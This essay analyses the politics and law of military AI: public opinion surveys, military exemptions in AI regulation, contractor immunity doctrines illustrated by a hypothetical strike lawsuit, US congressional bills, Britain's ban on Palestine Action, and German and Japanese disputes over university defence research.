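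To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may think their country needs a dangerous technology if others have it, or that people who see great risks may simply regard AI as important. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. The survey firm, Ipsos, removed respondents who gave suspiciously uniform answers, but it could have missed people with a milder tendency to agree. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right.

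Other results do not fit the idea of a race with a rival very well. Jungherr and colleagues expected people with little faith in international rules to want military AI more, but they wanted it less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more also supported military AI more, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States, where officials most often invoke China to justify these weapons. These results do not test the argument directly, however, because someone can distrust a government without believing that it is about to win an arms race.

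The scores also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents answered "cannot assess" to all six questions, or to some of them and left the rest blank, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. These respondents were more likely to see few benefits in AI and to oppose lethal autonomy on principle. If they made up their minds, average support would probably fall a little.

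### Disliking AI and accepting military AI

Americans are much more worried about AI in general. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of adults held that view and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

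These answers are compatible with support for military AI, partly because the questions are different. A person can think that AI is developing too fast and still approve of software that finds a supply route. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, concluded that opinions depend heavily on where it is used. People tend to welcome AI that helps a human expert and distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights. Five of the six uses in the nine-country survey sound more like helping an expert than replacing human judgement or threatening rights, and all six are far removed from respondents' jobs, schools and doctors.

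Fear of AI can also lead people to support developing it, because a voter who thinks AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity may conclude that it is too powerful to leave to China. Many Americans also trust the military far more than they trust technology companies, so they may accept AI projects from the military that they would resent from a technology company.

Whether this tolerance lasts could depend on why people turn against AI. People who become more afraid of AI's power might still support its military use, but those who stop believing that AI benefits society would probably support it less, if the link that Jungherr and colleagues found is causal. A wave of job losses unrelated to weapons could therefore damage military AI's reputation more than a campaign about killer robots would.

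People can also accept a capability but reject the powers a government claims in order to get it. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll of 1,251 likely voters, conducted in March 2026 during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In the poll, 53 per cent opposed letting the government "compel" companies to hand over "unrestricted access" to their AI for military operations. When the purpose was to analyse Americans' personal data, 66 per cent were opposed, including 52 per cent of Republicans.

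Demand Progress, which commissioned the poll, campaigns against government surveillance. Its press release paraphrases the questions instead of printing them, and words such as "compel" and "unrestricted" encourage respondents to say no. A milder question might easily have reduced the 53 per cent to a minority. The 13-point gap between the two answers is more informative because both questions used similar language. It suggests that voters find military necessity a better justification than domestic surveillance, though it still does not persuade most of them. In the terms of securitization theory, many of these voters rejected an exceptional measure, but they may not have rejected military AI itself.

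### Question wording

Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, illustrate the problem of wording in polls with a question about whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People who don't know what a phased cyclotron is can still answer, because most have an opinion about terrorism. Millar and Moon see the same problem in a 2012 Washington Post and ABC News poll on drone strikes against terrorist suspects. The newspaper reported that the American public loved drones, but they thought the public might only have liked the idea of getting rid of terrorists.

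Survey questions that give no purpose for AI weapons are also biased, because respondents are left to imagine something like the Terminator. A single figure for "support for AI weapons" is therefore almost meaningless. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable because all respondents read similar wording. For example, support fell in all nine countries when a machine would kill without human intervention.

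Hypothetical questions also make drastic choices easy. For their 2013 article *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about attacking a terrorist laboratory in Syria. In one version, 52 per cent were willing to approve a nuclear strike that was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Respondents did not have to see the bodies or hear opposing arguments, so a president would take a considerable risk by relying on that figure.

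### Opinion and salience

American gun laws show that people can prefer a policy without giving it much weight when they vote. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, polls found that around 90 per cent of Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. The following April, a bill to require them won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of the bill were a small minority, but senators knew that many of them would vote on that issue alone.

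Polls on military AI mostly measure preferences. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate people found each use, not whether they would abandon a party over it. They describe public opinion as conditionally permissive, meaning that most people tolerate military AI as long as a human remains in charge of killing. A government can rely on that tolerance for years unless opponents are prepared to vote, strike or boycott. It then needs enough enthusiastic supporters to outweigh them.

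Low public attention therefore protects AI weapons laboratories for now, but it also means their support is shallow. People who have barely thought about targeting software can change their minds about it without giving up anything they care about. The November 2026 elections show how much AI matters to voters better than any of these surveys do, because voters had to weigh AI against their other concerns.

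### Opinion after a real incident

A disaster could change both what people think and how much they care. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorted attitudes to autonomous weapons by whether people held them as moral convictions and whether they concerned the nature of the weapon or its results. In two national surveys, moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. These findings suggest that someone who believes a machine must never decide to kill will probably go on believing it even if the weapon turns out to be accurate, while someone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths could move either way on the evidence.

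This fits earlier research on drones. Carpenter cites Sarah Kreps's finding that support for drone strikes fell when pollsters stopped assuming that the strikes were legal and effective, and fell further when they mentioned civilian casualties. So a government whose AI weapon kills the wrong people would lose some supporters who had accepted the security argument only because they believed the weapon worked.

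It is unclear whether the public would blame a laboratory if its weapon killed civilians by mistake. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, one of which described a mistake that killed civilians. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, but the more autonomous it was, the less they blamed its military operator. Some of that blame might pass to the company that built the system or the politicians who approved it, or people might treat the deaths as an accident and blame nobody much.

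The strike on the girls' school in Minab could have been a test, but Ipsos finished the nine-country survey on 2 March 2026, too soon after the strike to capture any lasting change in opinion. The public is also unlikely to turn against a technology over an error that nobody has yet traced to it.

Self-driving cars offer a rough comparison. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent a month after the crash, and was still 71 per cent a year later. But the share had changed even more during 2017, a year without a comparable disaster, falling from 78 to 63 per cent. Uber suspended its tests and sold its self-driving business in 2020, while its competitor Waymo continued operating.

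## Legal exemptions and immunities for military AI

Voters who worry about AI often ask for regulation, and a government can give them a strict law that exempts weapons work. The European Union has already done so. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, so its weapons makers rely more on older rules that stop injured people from suing them or from winning. Ministers like such protections because they are already in place, so nobody has to propose them during a backlash.

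### Carve-outs in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on anyone who makes or uses "high-risk" systems. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whatever kind of organisation they give the work to. Because the exemption depends on a system's purpose, a private company that makes attack drones gets the same treatment as an army.

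The Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes. According to its preamble, if a firm sells one image-recognition system to both an army and a police force, the system has to meet the Act's requirements, although the army's own use of it stays exempt. A military system later used for police work or disaster relief also comes under the Act. A company that makes only defence products can therefore avoid the law altogether, whereas OpenAI is exempt only for its military products and European regulators can still apply the Act to ChatGPT.

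The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" completely, so an army's AI is subject to no conditions under the convention. Article 3(2) also lets states exempt national security work outside defence, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI, on the loose condition that they respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions.

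In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules requiring federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as software that helps decide a veteran's benefits, before using it. Agencies must also assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. The rules do not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, such as software for choosing targets. Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, for command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll.

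### Arguments for and against the carve-outs

European negotiators had limited power to apply AI rules to armies. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its responsibilities. These limits explain the European exemptions well, but they don't justify the American one, because the US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

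Defenders also point out that armies are already subject to the law of armed conflict. It requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, which makes it an awkward way to regulate weapons designed to kill people.

The need for secrecy justifies a narrower exemption for military AI than the AI Act provides. Regulators need documents about how a system works and where it fails, and those documents could help an enemy. But the Act already lets police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, and lawmakers could have done something similar for defence.

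Critics object that much military AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system has civilian and military purposes. A model that drafts a company's emails can also summarise intelligence about a target, so the line between civilian and military products is hard to draw and can easily be moved. National security is also a wider category than defence and can cover the surveillance of a country's own residents, so an AI law that exempts national security may not protect them from that surveillance.

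The more serious complaint is that lawmakers exempted military AI from civilian law without writing other rules for it. Even people who support the exemption can make this complaint. Governments review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol, although it conducts reviews under its own policy. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress, but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report any waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

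### A lawsuit over a mistaken strike

If regulators have no power over an AI weapons laboratory, its victims might still sue it. Suppose an American strike abroad kills a man and his two children in a delivery van. A targeting tool had labelled the van a missile launcher, and an officer approved the strike within a minute. The man's widow sues the American company that made the tool, alleging negligent design.

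A person harmed by a military AI system would sue the company that built it because she would have almost no chance against the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims that arise from combat in time of war and claims that arise in a foreign country.

**Immunity for combat activities.** The 1946 Act does not extend these exclusions to contractors, but several courts have. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all their claims. It held that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they fire on, even by mistake, and that the makers of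 their weapons should not owe one either. The widow's case is similar, so the company would cite *Koohi* first.

Her best reply would be *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026). A suicide bomber who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan badly injured an American soldier, who sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. The Supreme Court let the suit continue because the military had not ordered or authorised the conduct the soldier complained of. The widow could get past this stage if, for example, the company had installed an update without military approval or skipped contractually required tests on civilian vehicles. If the company did only what the military told it to do, her case would probably end there.

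The government can intervene in lawsuits in which it is not a defendant and, under the state secrets privilege, withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. When the Air Force declassified the report decades later, critics found that it described maintenance failures and contained few secrets.

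The company cannot claim the privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must claim it after considering the matter personally, and a judge then decides whether the danger from disclosure is real enough. The Pentagon would probably want to withhold the tool's training data, its error rates and the record of the strike. Losing evidence can end a case. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), men accused a flight-planning company of helping the CIA send them abroad to be tortured. An appeals court dismissed their suit because it saw no way to hear the case without risking secrets. The widow could continue if she could prove her claim from public material, such as a published investigation of the strike, and if the company did not need secret evidence to defend itself.

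**The government contractor defence.** David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a maker of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

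1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government should decide how to trade off safety against combat performance when designing military equipment. It added that contractors who had to pay for those decisions would raise their prices, so the public would end up paying anyway.

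In the widow's case, a specification that only required a tool that "identifies missile launchers accurately" might be too vague, because it would leave all the important design choices to the company. The company would have a stronger defence if Pentagon engineers had examined the training data and approved how confident the tool had to be before it flagged a target. It would then have to show that the tool it delivered was the one they had approved, which would be harder if it had retrained the model since. Finally, the widow's lawyers would look for internal tests. The company would lose the defence if it knew that its tool confused vans with launchers at dusk and failed to tell the Pentagon, which did not know.

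*Boyle* applies more easily to some laboratories than to others. A defence company that builds a weapon to order can often produce extensive government specifications. A general AI company sells the military a model it has already designed for millions of other customers, so it may struggle to show that the government specified much of the design.

**Indemnity.** Even if the widow defeats all these defences and proves that the tool caused the deaths, the company may not have to pay her. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, and the presidential order that implements it allow the government to promise to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks". The contract has to define the risk. The promise can include legal costs, but it normally covers only what insurance does not pay. The government does not have to pay if the company's senior managers were guilty of wilful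 misconduct or bad faith.

If the government indemnifies a company that makes military AI, the government pays the damages, but a widow can still sue the company over her spouse's death. The company might therefore still face a public trial that reveals embarrassing documents and upsets its employees. The publicity would do the most harm to a general AI company, because it has other customers to lose.

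### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

Contractors sometimes lose in court. CACI, an American company, supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American soldiers tortured detainees in 2003 and 2004. Three former detainees sued, accusing CACI's staff of conspiring with the soldiers to abuse them. In November 2024 a federal jury in Virginia found CACI liable and awarded each man $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages. CACI appealed, and in September 2025 the case was before the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia.

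The government had claimed state secrets over the interrogators' identities, but the trial went ahead without that information, and CACI lost. Immunity for combat did not protect the company, although it had in an earlier case over abuse at the same prison. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), an appeals court in Washington threw out claims by other Abu Ghraib detainees against CACI and a second contractor because CACI's staff had been working under military command.

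The men who sued in Virginia won under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain serious violations of international law. These include torture, which no government can lawfully authorise. An honest mistake about a van doesn't qualify, so the widow could not sue under the statute without evidence of something much worse than carelessness. The men's case also took 16 years to reach a verdict. Few families could sustain a case for that long without the support of a human rights organisation, and a company could sell several generations of targeting software in the meantime.

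### Attempts to bind the military

Congress could set limits on military AI in advance, whereas lawsuits come after the deaths. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113). It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The department also could not use AI to monitor or target people in the United States without a specific legal basis in each case, or use autonomous weapons for lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

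The defence secretary could waive only the prohibition on autonomous weapons, for a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the system was no more likely than a trained human operator to do something its commander had not intended. Congress would hear about each waiver within five days. The second requirement would become easier to meet as the weapons improved, though it might seem demanding now.

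Sen. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act opens by stating that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes the bill's prohibitions as a way to reserve a few very consequential decisions for people. The prohibitions apply to the Pentagon's use of AI, so a company could build a fully autonomous weapon and sell it to an ally without violating them.

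Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, proposed tighter restrictions on military uses of AI in June. She had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill, but she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence policy bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). This was sensible because Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, and most separate bills never become law.

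The Senate Armed Services Committee did put rules on AI in its draft of that bill the same month. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. For lethal force, the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive that has never been clearly defined.

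The committee tried to define the phrase. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. These duties would add to the laboratories' work and could produce evidence for lawsuits. The widow's lawyers would immediately ask for the targeting records, although the Pentagon could still claim that they were secret.

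Much would depend on who did the testing, and the committee gave an important part of it to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban using AI to monitor or target individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

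The committee's Republican majority accepted most of these limits from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Slotkin had expected the draft to include her own proposals too, explaining in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that they would not have got in if they were controversial. The same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Senators from both parties could support the limits because the limits left the weapons programmes in place.

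The House showed less interest in restrictions than the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill, *FY27 NDAA*, promises faster development of autonomous systems and mentions no limits on them. The committee's list of proposed sections does include a programme for reporting AI incidents and an update of the policy on autonomous systems, alongside a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found the House generally friendlier to industry than the Senate, so the Senate's rules had to get through negotiations with a less sympathetic chamber.

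The Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The House published a version the same day under the title *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) put the total it authorised at $1.141 trillion. The autonomy provisions in the House text's procurement and research sections mostly promote AI weapons. The bill would create test corridors for small drones, set autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and order a plan for using drones in reconnaissance.

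None of the section headings in those two parts mentions human judgment or nuclear launch. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules elsewhere in the bill, since the House committee had earlier put its policy on autonomous systems in a separate part, on cyberspace. The help for drones has survived, but it is uncertain whether the limits on lethal force and nuclear launch have.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

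Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have proposed a much harsher law that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also ban systems with any of several "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

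It is unclear whether the bill would bind the armed forces. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and they don't mention the armed forces or any exemption for them. The bill's wording on precursor traits is narrower. It provides that "no person" may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026).

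The difference could matter because American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption to the US Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A definition in the bill that covered federal agencies would override the presumption. Without one, the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply to it. The sponsors propose prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for entities, which supports that reading because a court cannot dissolve the Army.

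The presumption is not absolute, though. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose private communications applied to federal agents who tapped telephones. A judge who thought that Congress had restricted AI to prevent human extinction might well conclude that the restrictions also applied to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's suppliers would have a much weaker argument, because OpenAI and Anduril are legal persons whoever their customer is. Without an exemption, the ban would apply to any system of theirs with a forbidden trait, including one built for the military. It probably wouldn't cover most targeting software, because recognising a missile launcher is not a precursor to superintelligence. The general-purpose models that the military now uses are more likely to be covered. Sanders and Casar have themselves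 described current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, and Reason points out that the bill lists both abilities as precursor traits.

The ban could even apply to the government's own nuclear weapons laboratories. Private organisations run Los Alamos and Sandia under contract, so a court could treat the operators as persons, and such a laboratory might reasonably want an AI system that helps design nuclear weapons.

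## How states protect defence research from protest and campus bans

An exemption from AI law does not protect a weapons laboratory from activists who wreck its factory or universities that refuse to work with it. Britain has used terrorism law against a protest group that attacked arms factories. The German state of Bavaria has barred its universities from ruling out military research, and Japan has offered researchers money for such work and reorganised the academy that urged them not to take it. None of these disputes began over AI, but companies that make AI weapons need factories, graduates and university departments just as other arms makers do.

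### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action, founded in 2020, set out to close the British operations of Elbit Systems, an Israeli company that makes military drones and software for flying them in swarms. Its members broke into factories and smashed equipment, and also targeted banks and other firms they thought helped Elbit. They objected to Israel's treatment of Palestinians, not to AI. On 20 June 2025, three activists broke into Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force base, and damaged two aircraft with red paint and crowbars. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group as a terrorist organisation. Parliament approved the ban, which took effect on 5 July.

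Under the Terrorism Act 2000, serious damage to property counts as terrorism if the people responsible act for a political cause and mean to influence the government or intimidate part of the public. Belonging to a banned group, or inviting support for it, carries up to 14 years in prison, and displaying a sign that suggests support carries up to six months. Cooper's advisers told her they knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property, according to the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). Lawyers for Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, argued in their *Respondent's Skeleton Argument* (2026) that no minister had ever used the power against a protest group that took direct action on grounds of conscience.

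Cooper justified the ban partly as a way to protect the arms industry. She told Parliament that the country's "defence enterprise is vital to the nation's national security" and that the group had attacked firms supplying Ukraine and NATO. Securitization theory describes arguments of this kind.

Ammori challenged the ban, and on 13 February 2026 three High Court judges ruled it unlawful in *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). They held that Cooper had broken her own published policy by treating the extra police powers that come with any ban as a reason to impose this one. They also found the ban disproportionate, because very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism and prosecutors could deal with those under ordinary criminal law. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

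In June, five Court of Appeal judges reversed the decision. They held that Cooper could consider the practical advantages of a ban and everything the group did, since lesser attacks might show where the campaign was heading. They conceded that her decision "may have been borderline" but gave her wide latitude because it concerned national security. If that reasoning stands, a minister will not need an overwhelming case to ban a group in order to protect a weapons laboratory. Green (2026) complained in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that the law was already broad and that ministers now had broad powers as well.

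The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal over the Palestine Action ban on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its decision, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Her barrister told the judges that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The government's barrister replied that serious damage to property could be terrorism even if nobody intended to endanger life. The court had not ruled by early December, so the ban remained in force.

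### Protection from crime and suppression of dissent

After one raid on an Elbit factory, insurers paid out well over £1 million, according to Woolwich Crown Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Prosecuting the raiders is poor evidence that governments give weapons laboratories special protection, because any business attacked with sledgehammers could expect the same help from police and prosecutors.

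The ban is better evidence because it also applies to people who have not damaged anything. By early February 2026, prosecutors had charged 412 of the people arrested in 2025 for supporting the group, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026). Eight of the charges were for inviting support, and the rest were for displaying it.

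People in Britain can still demonstrate outside Elbit's sites and call for the company to close, as long as they do not support Palestine Action. But the Court of Appeal accepted that many law-abiding people might stay silent because they feared committing an offence or did not understand what the law prohibited. This "chilling effect" is the main reason to regard the ban as a restriction on lawful dissent as well as a measure against crime.

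The government's best argument for the ban is that prosecuting individuals would not stop the organisation. Palestine Action had published a manual on forming secret cells and avoiding arrest. Counter-terrorism police told Cooper that charging the members of one cell after a raid did not affect the group's leaders, recruitment or funding. The judges added that police may not have evidence of a plot until it is too late to prevent the crime.

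Britain has nevertheless defeated a similar campaign without a ban. From 1999, animal rights activists tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals, by threatening its staff and suppliers. When its bank and insurers withdrew, the government insured the company and arranged for the Bank of England to handle its accounts. Parliament created offences in 2005 to protect animal research companies from intimidation, and courts later jailed the campaign's leaders for conspiracy to blackmail. The company survived, and the campaign ended in 2014.

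That approach took 15 years, which a frightened company might consider too long. But it dealt with the same danger Geoffrey Miller predicted for AI laboratories, the loss of banks and suppliers, and people were still free to hold a sign supporting the activists.

Ammori's lawyers pointed to an animal rights group that had caused about £1 million of damage and had not been banned. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because nobody had assessed that group as concerned in terrorism. The ruling may settle the legal question of discrimination, but it leaves open whether a government needs a ban to protect a company.

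### Whether the ban enlarged the opposition

Cooper's advisers had predicted that the penalties would "deter rather than embolden individuals". Instead, many people sat in public squares holding signs that read "I oppose genocide, I support Palestine Action" and waited for the police to arrest them.

Arrests rose sharply after the ban. In June 2025 officials told Cooper that Palestine Action had carried out 158 direct actions since the previous August, and that police had made 159 arrests. Between the ban and the end of the year, police made 2,779 arrests for supporting the group, compared with 250 terrorism arrests of all kinds in 2024. By November 2026 the total for supporting Palestine Action had reached about 4,200, according to a campaign group quoted in Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026). More than 300 of those arrests took place in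 London on the Saturday before the Supreme Court hearing.

But we can't infer from these figures that opposition grew seventeenfold, because most of the later arrests were for an offence that the ban created. Holding the same sign was legal in June 2025. The earlier arrests came from a campaign of break-ins and damage, which far fewer people would join. Ammori's lawyers say the group had hundreds of thousands of social media followers before the ban, so many of the people with signs may have been sympathisers who previously had no reason to get arrested.

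Arrests did not rise steadily after the ban either. Home Office figures imply that police made 1,634 arrests for supporting Palestine Action from July to September 2025 and 1,145 from October to December. The Circuit (2026), a security industry newsletter, gives a total of 2,819 for the year to March 2026, only 40 more than at the end of December. Unless officials revised the earlier figures, arrests almost stopped between January and March. Protesters may have held fewer demonstrations, or the police may have changed their approach, particularly after the High Court ruling in February. Arrests then resumed, and the Associated Press (2026) put the total at more than 3,300 by June.

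The arrests show that the threat of a terrorism conviction failed to deter a few thousand people, though it may have deterred many others. The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed decades of research in 2007 and found no consistent answer to whether repression reduces or increases dissent. Karl-Dieter Opp and Wolfgang Roehl offered a possible explanation in 1990, after surveying opponents of nuclear power in West Germany. Repression directly discouraged people by making protest riskier. But when people thought the repression was illegitimate, it could also bring them closer to other activists, who encouraged them to protest more.

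Britain's ban on Palestine Action probably deterred some protesters and motivated others. The average age of people arrested for supporting the group in 2025 was 59, compared with 31 for other terrorism arrests. Younger people may have stayed away because a terrorism conviction could, for example, keep an engineer from starting a career. Pensioners have less to lose, and the ban may have given them a new reason to protest.

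It is harder to tell whether the ban protected the factories. A proper test would compare the number of raids before and after the ban, and arrests for holding signs do not measure raids. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that an Elbit site in Bristol, a frequent target, appeared to have closed. The reason is unclear, but banning a company's opponents does not guarantee that all its sites stay open.

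Much of the new opposition was also to the ban itself. Someone who joined a demonstration to defend free speech may have no opinion about drone software, and might stop protesting if the Supreme Court lifted the ban. So the ban seems to have increased opposition to the government more clearly than opposition to weapons research.

### Recruitment on British campuses

Weapons companies need engineers, but many British students object to these companies attending university careers fairs. Some companies cancelled visits because of protests. In 2025 ministers pressed universities to ensure that defence companies could recruit safely on campus. That September, the government promised in its Defence Industrial Strategy to create an alliance of universities to support defence research and skills.

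Universities have their own reasons to cooperate, since companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems pay for research and hire graduates. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism organisation, obtained emails in 2025 in which Loughborough University told Rolls-Royce that it would monitor social media for plans to protest at a careers fair. Looking for any planned protest goes beyond the ordinary security work of watching for threats of violence, and it may deter students who learn of it from organising peaceful protests.

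Since August 2025, English universities have had a stronger legal duty to take reasonably practicable steps to secure free speech. The duty covers students as well as visiting speakers, so it gives ministers no clear basis for demanding an end to peaceful protest at careers fairs. A university can move a noisy demonstration away from a recruiter's table, but students can still refuse to apply for the jobs.

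### Bavaria's law against civil clauses

Many German universities have a civil clause, a rule that commits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 universities and colleges now have one. Some are firm prohibitions, while others are little more than statements of principle. They can be hard to apply to dual-use research such as image recognition.

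Bavaria's parliament passed a law in July 2024 to support the German armed forces. It forbids universities to restrict their research to civilian uses and allows Germany and its NATO allies to use the results for military purposes. Universities are supposed to cooperate with the armed forces, and they must do so if the state government decides that national security requires it. Ministers said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made closer cooperation necessary. The state also has an economic interest in military research, because Helsing, which makes AI-guided drones, is based in Munich.

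The law had little immediate effect on civil clauses because no Bavarian state university was known to have one. It was a precaution against students and professors adopting them later. This made the law politically easier to pass, since it overturned no known clause.

In February 2025 an alliance that included the Bavarian branch of the education union GEW, peace groups and about 200 individuals challenged the law in the Bavarian Constitutional Court, arguing that it violated academic freedom and other rights. Bavaria lets anyone bring such a case, even someone the law does not personally affect.

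Supporters of the law also appeal to academic freedom, because a civil clause can let a majority of a university's governing body stop a colleague from doing lawful research. This is a good argument against strict civil clauses, but it does not justify requiring universities to cooperate with the armed forces, because a professor who wants to work on drones only needs the university's permission. The law does not order individual researchers to design weapons, so its effect would depend on how hard the state pressed a university whose staff refused.

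If the challengers won, Bavarian universities would regain the right to adopt civil clauses, but none would have to. A change of government could have as much effect as a court ruling. North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, required its universities to have civil clauses in 2014, and a new state government dropped the requirement in 2019. Universities there could still keep their clauses, which Bavaria does not allow.

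### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, a national academy that advises the government, declared in 1950 that scientists would never do research for war. Many of its members remembered how Japanese science had served the military before 1945. The council repeated the commitment in 1967, after it emerged that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan.

In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began offering grants for basic research that might have military uses. The fund's budget grew from ¥300 million that year to ¥11 billion in 2017, then roughly $100 million. In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its earlier statements against military research and criticised the fund for giving the government too much influence over research. The Council could not forbid anyone to apply, so it asked universities to review applications themselves.

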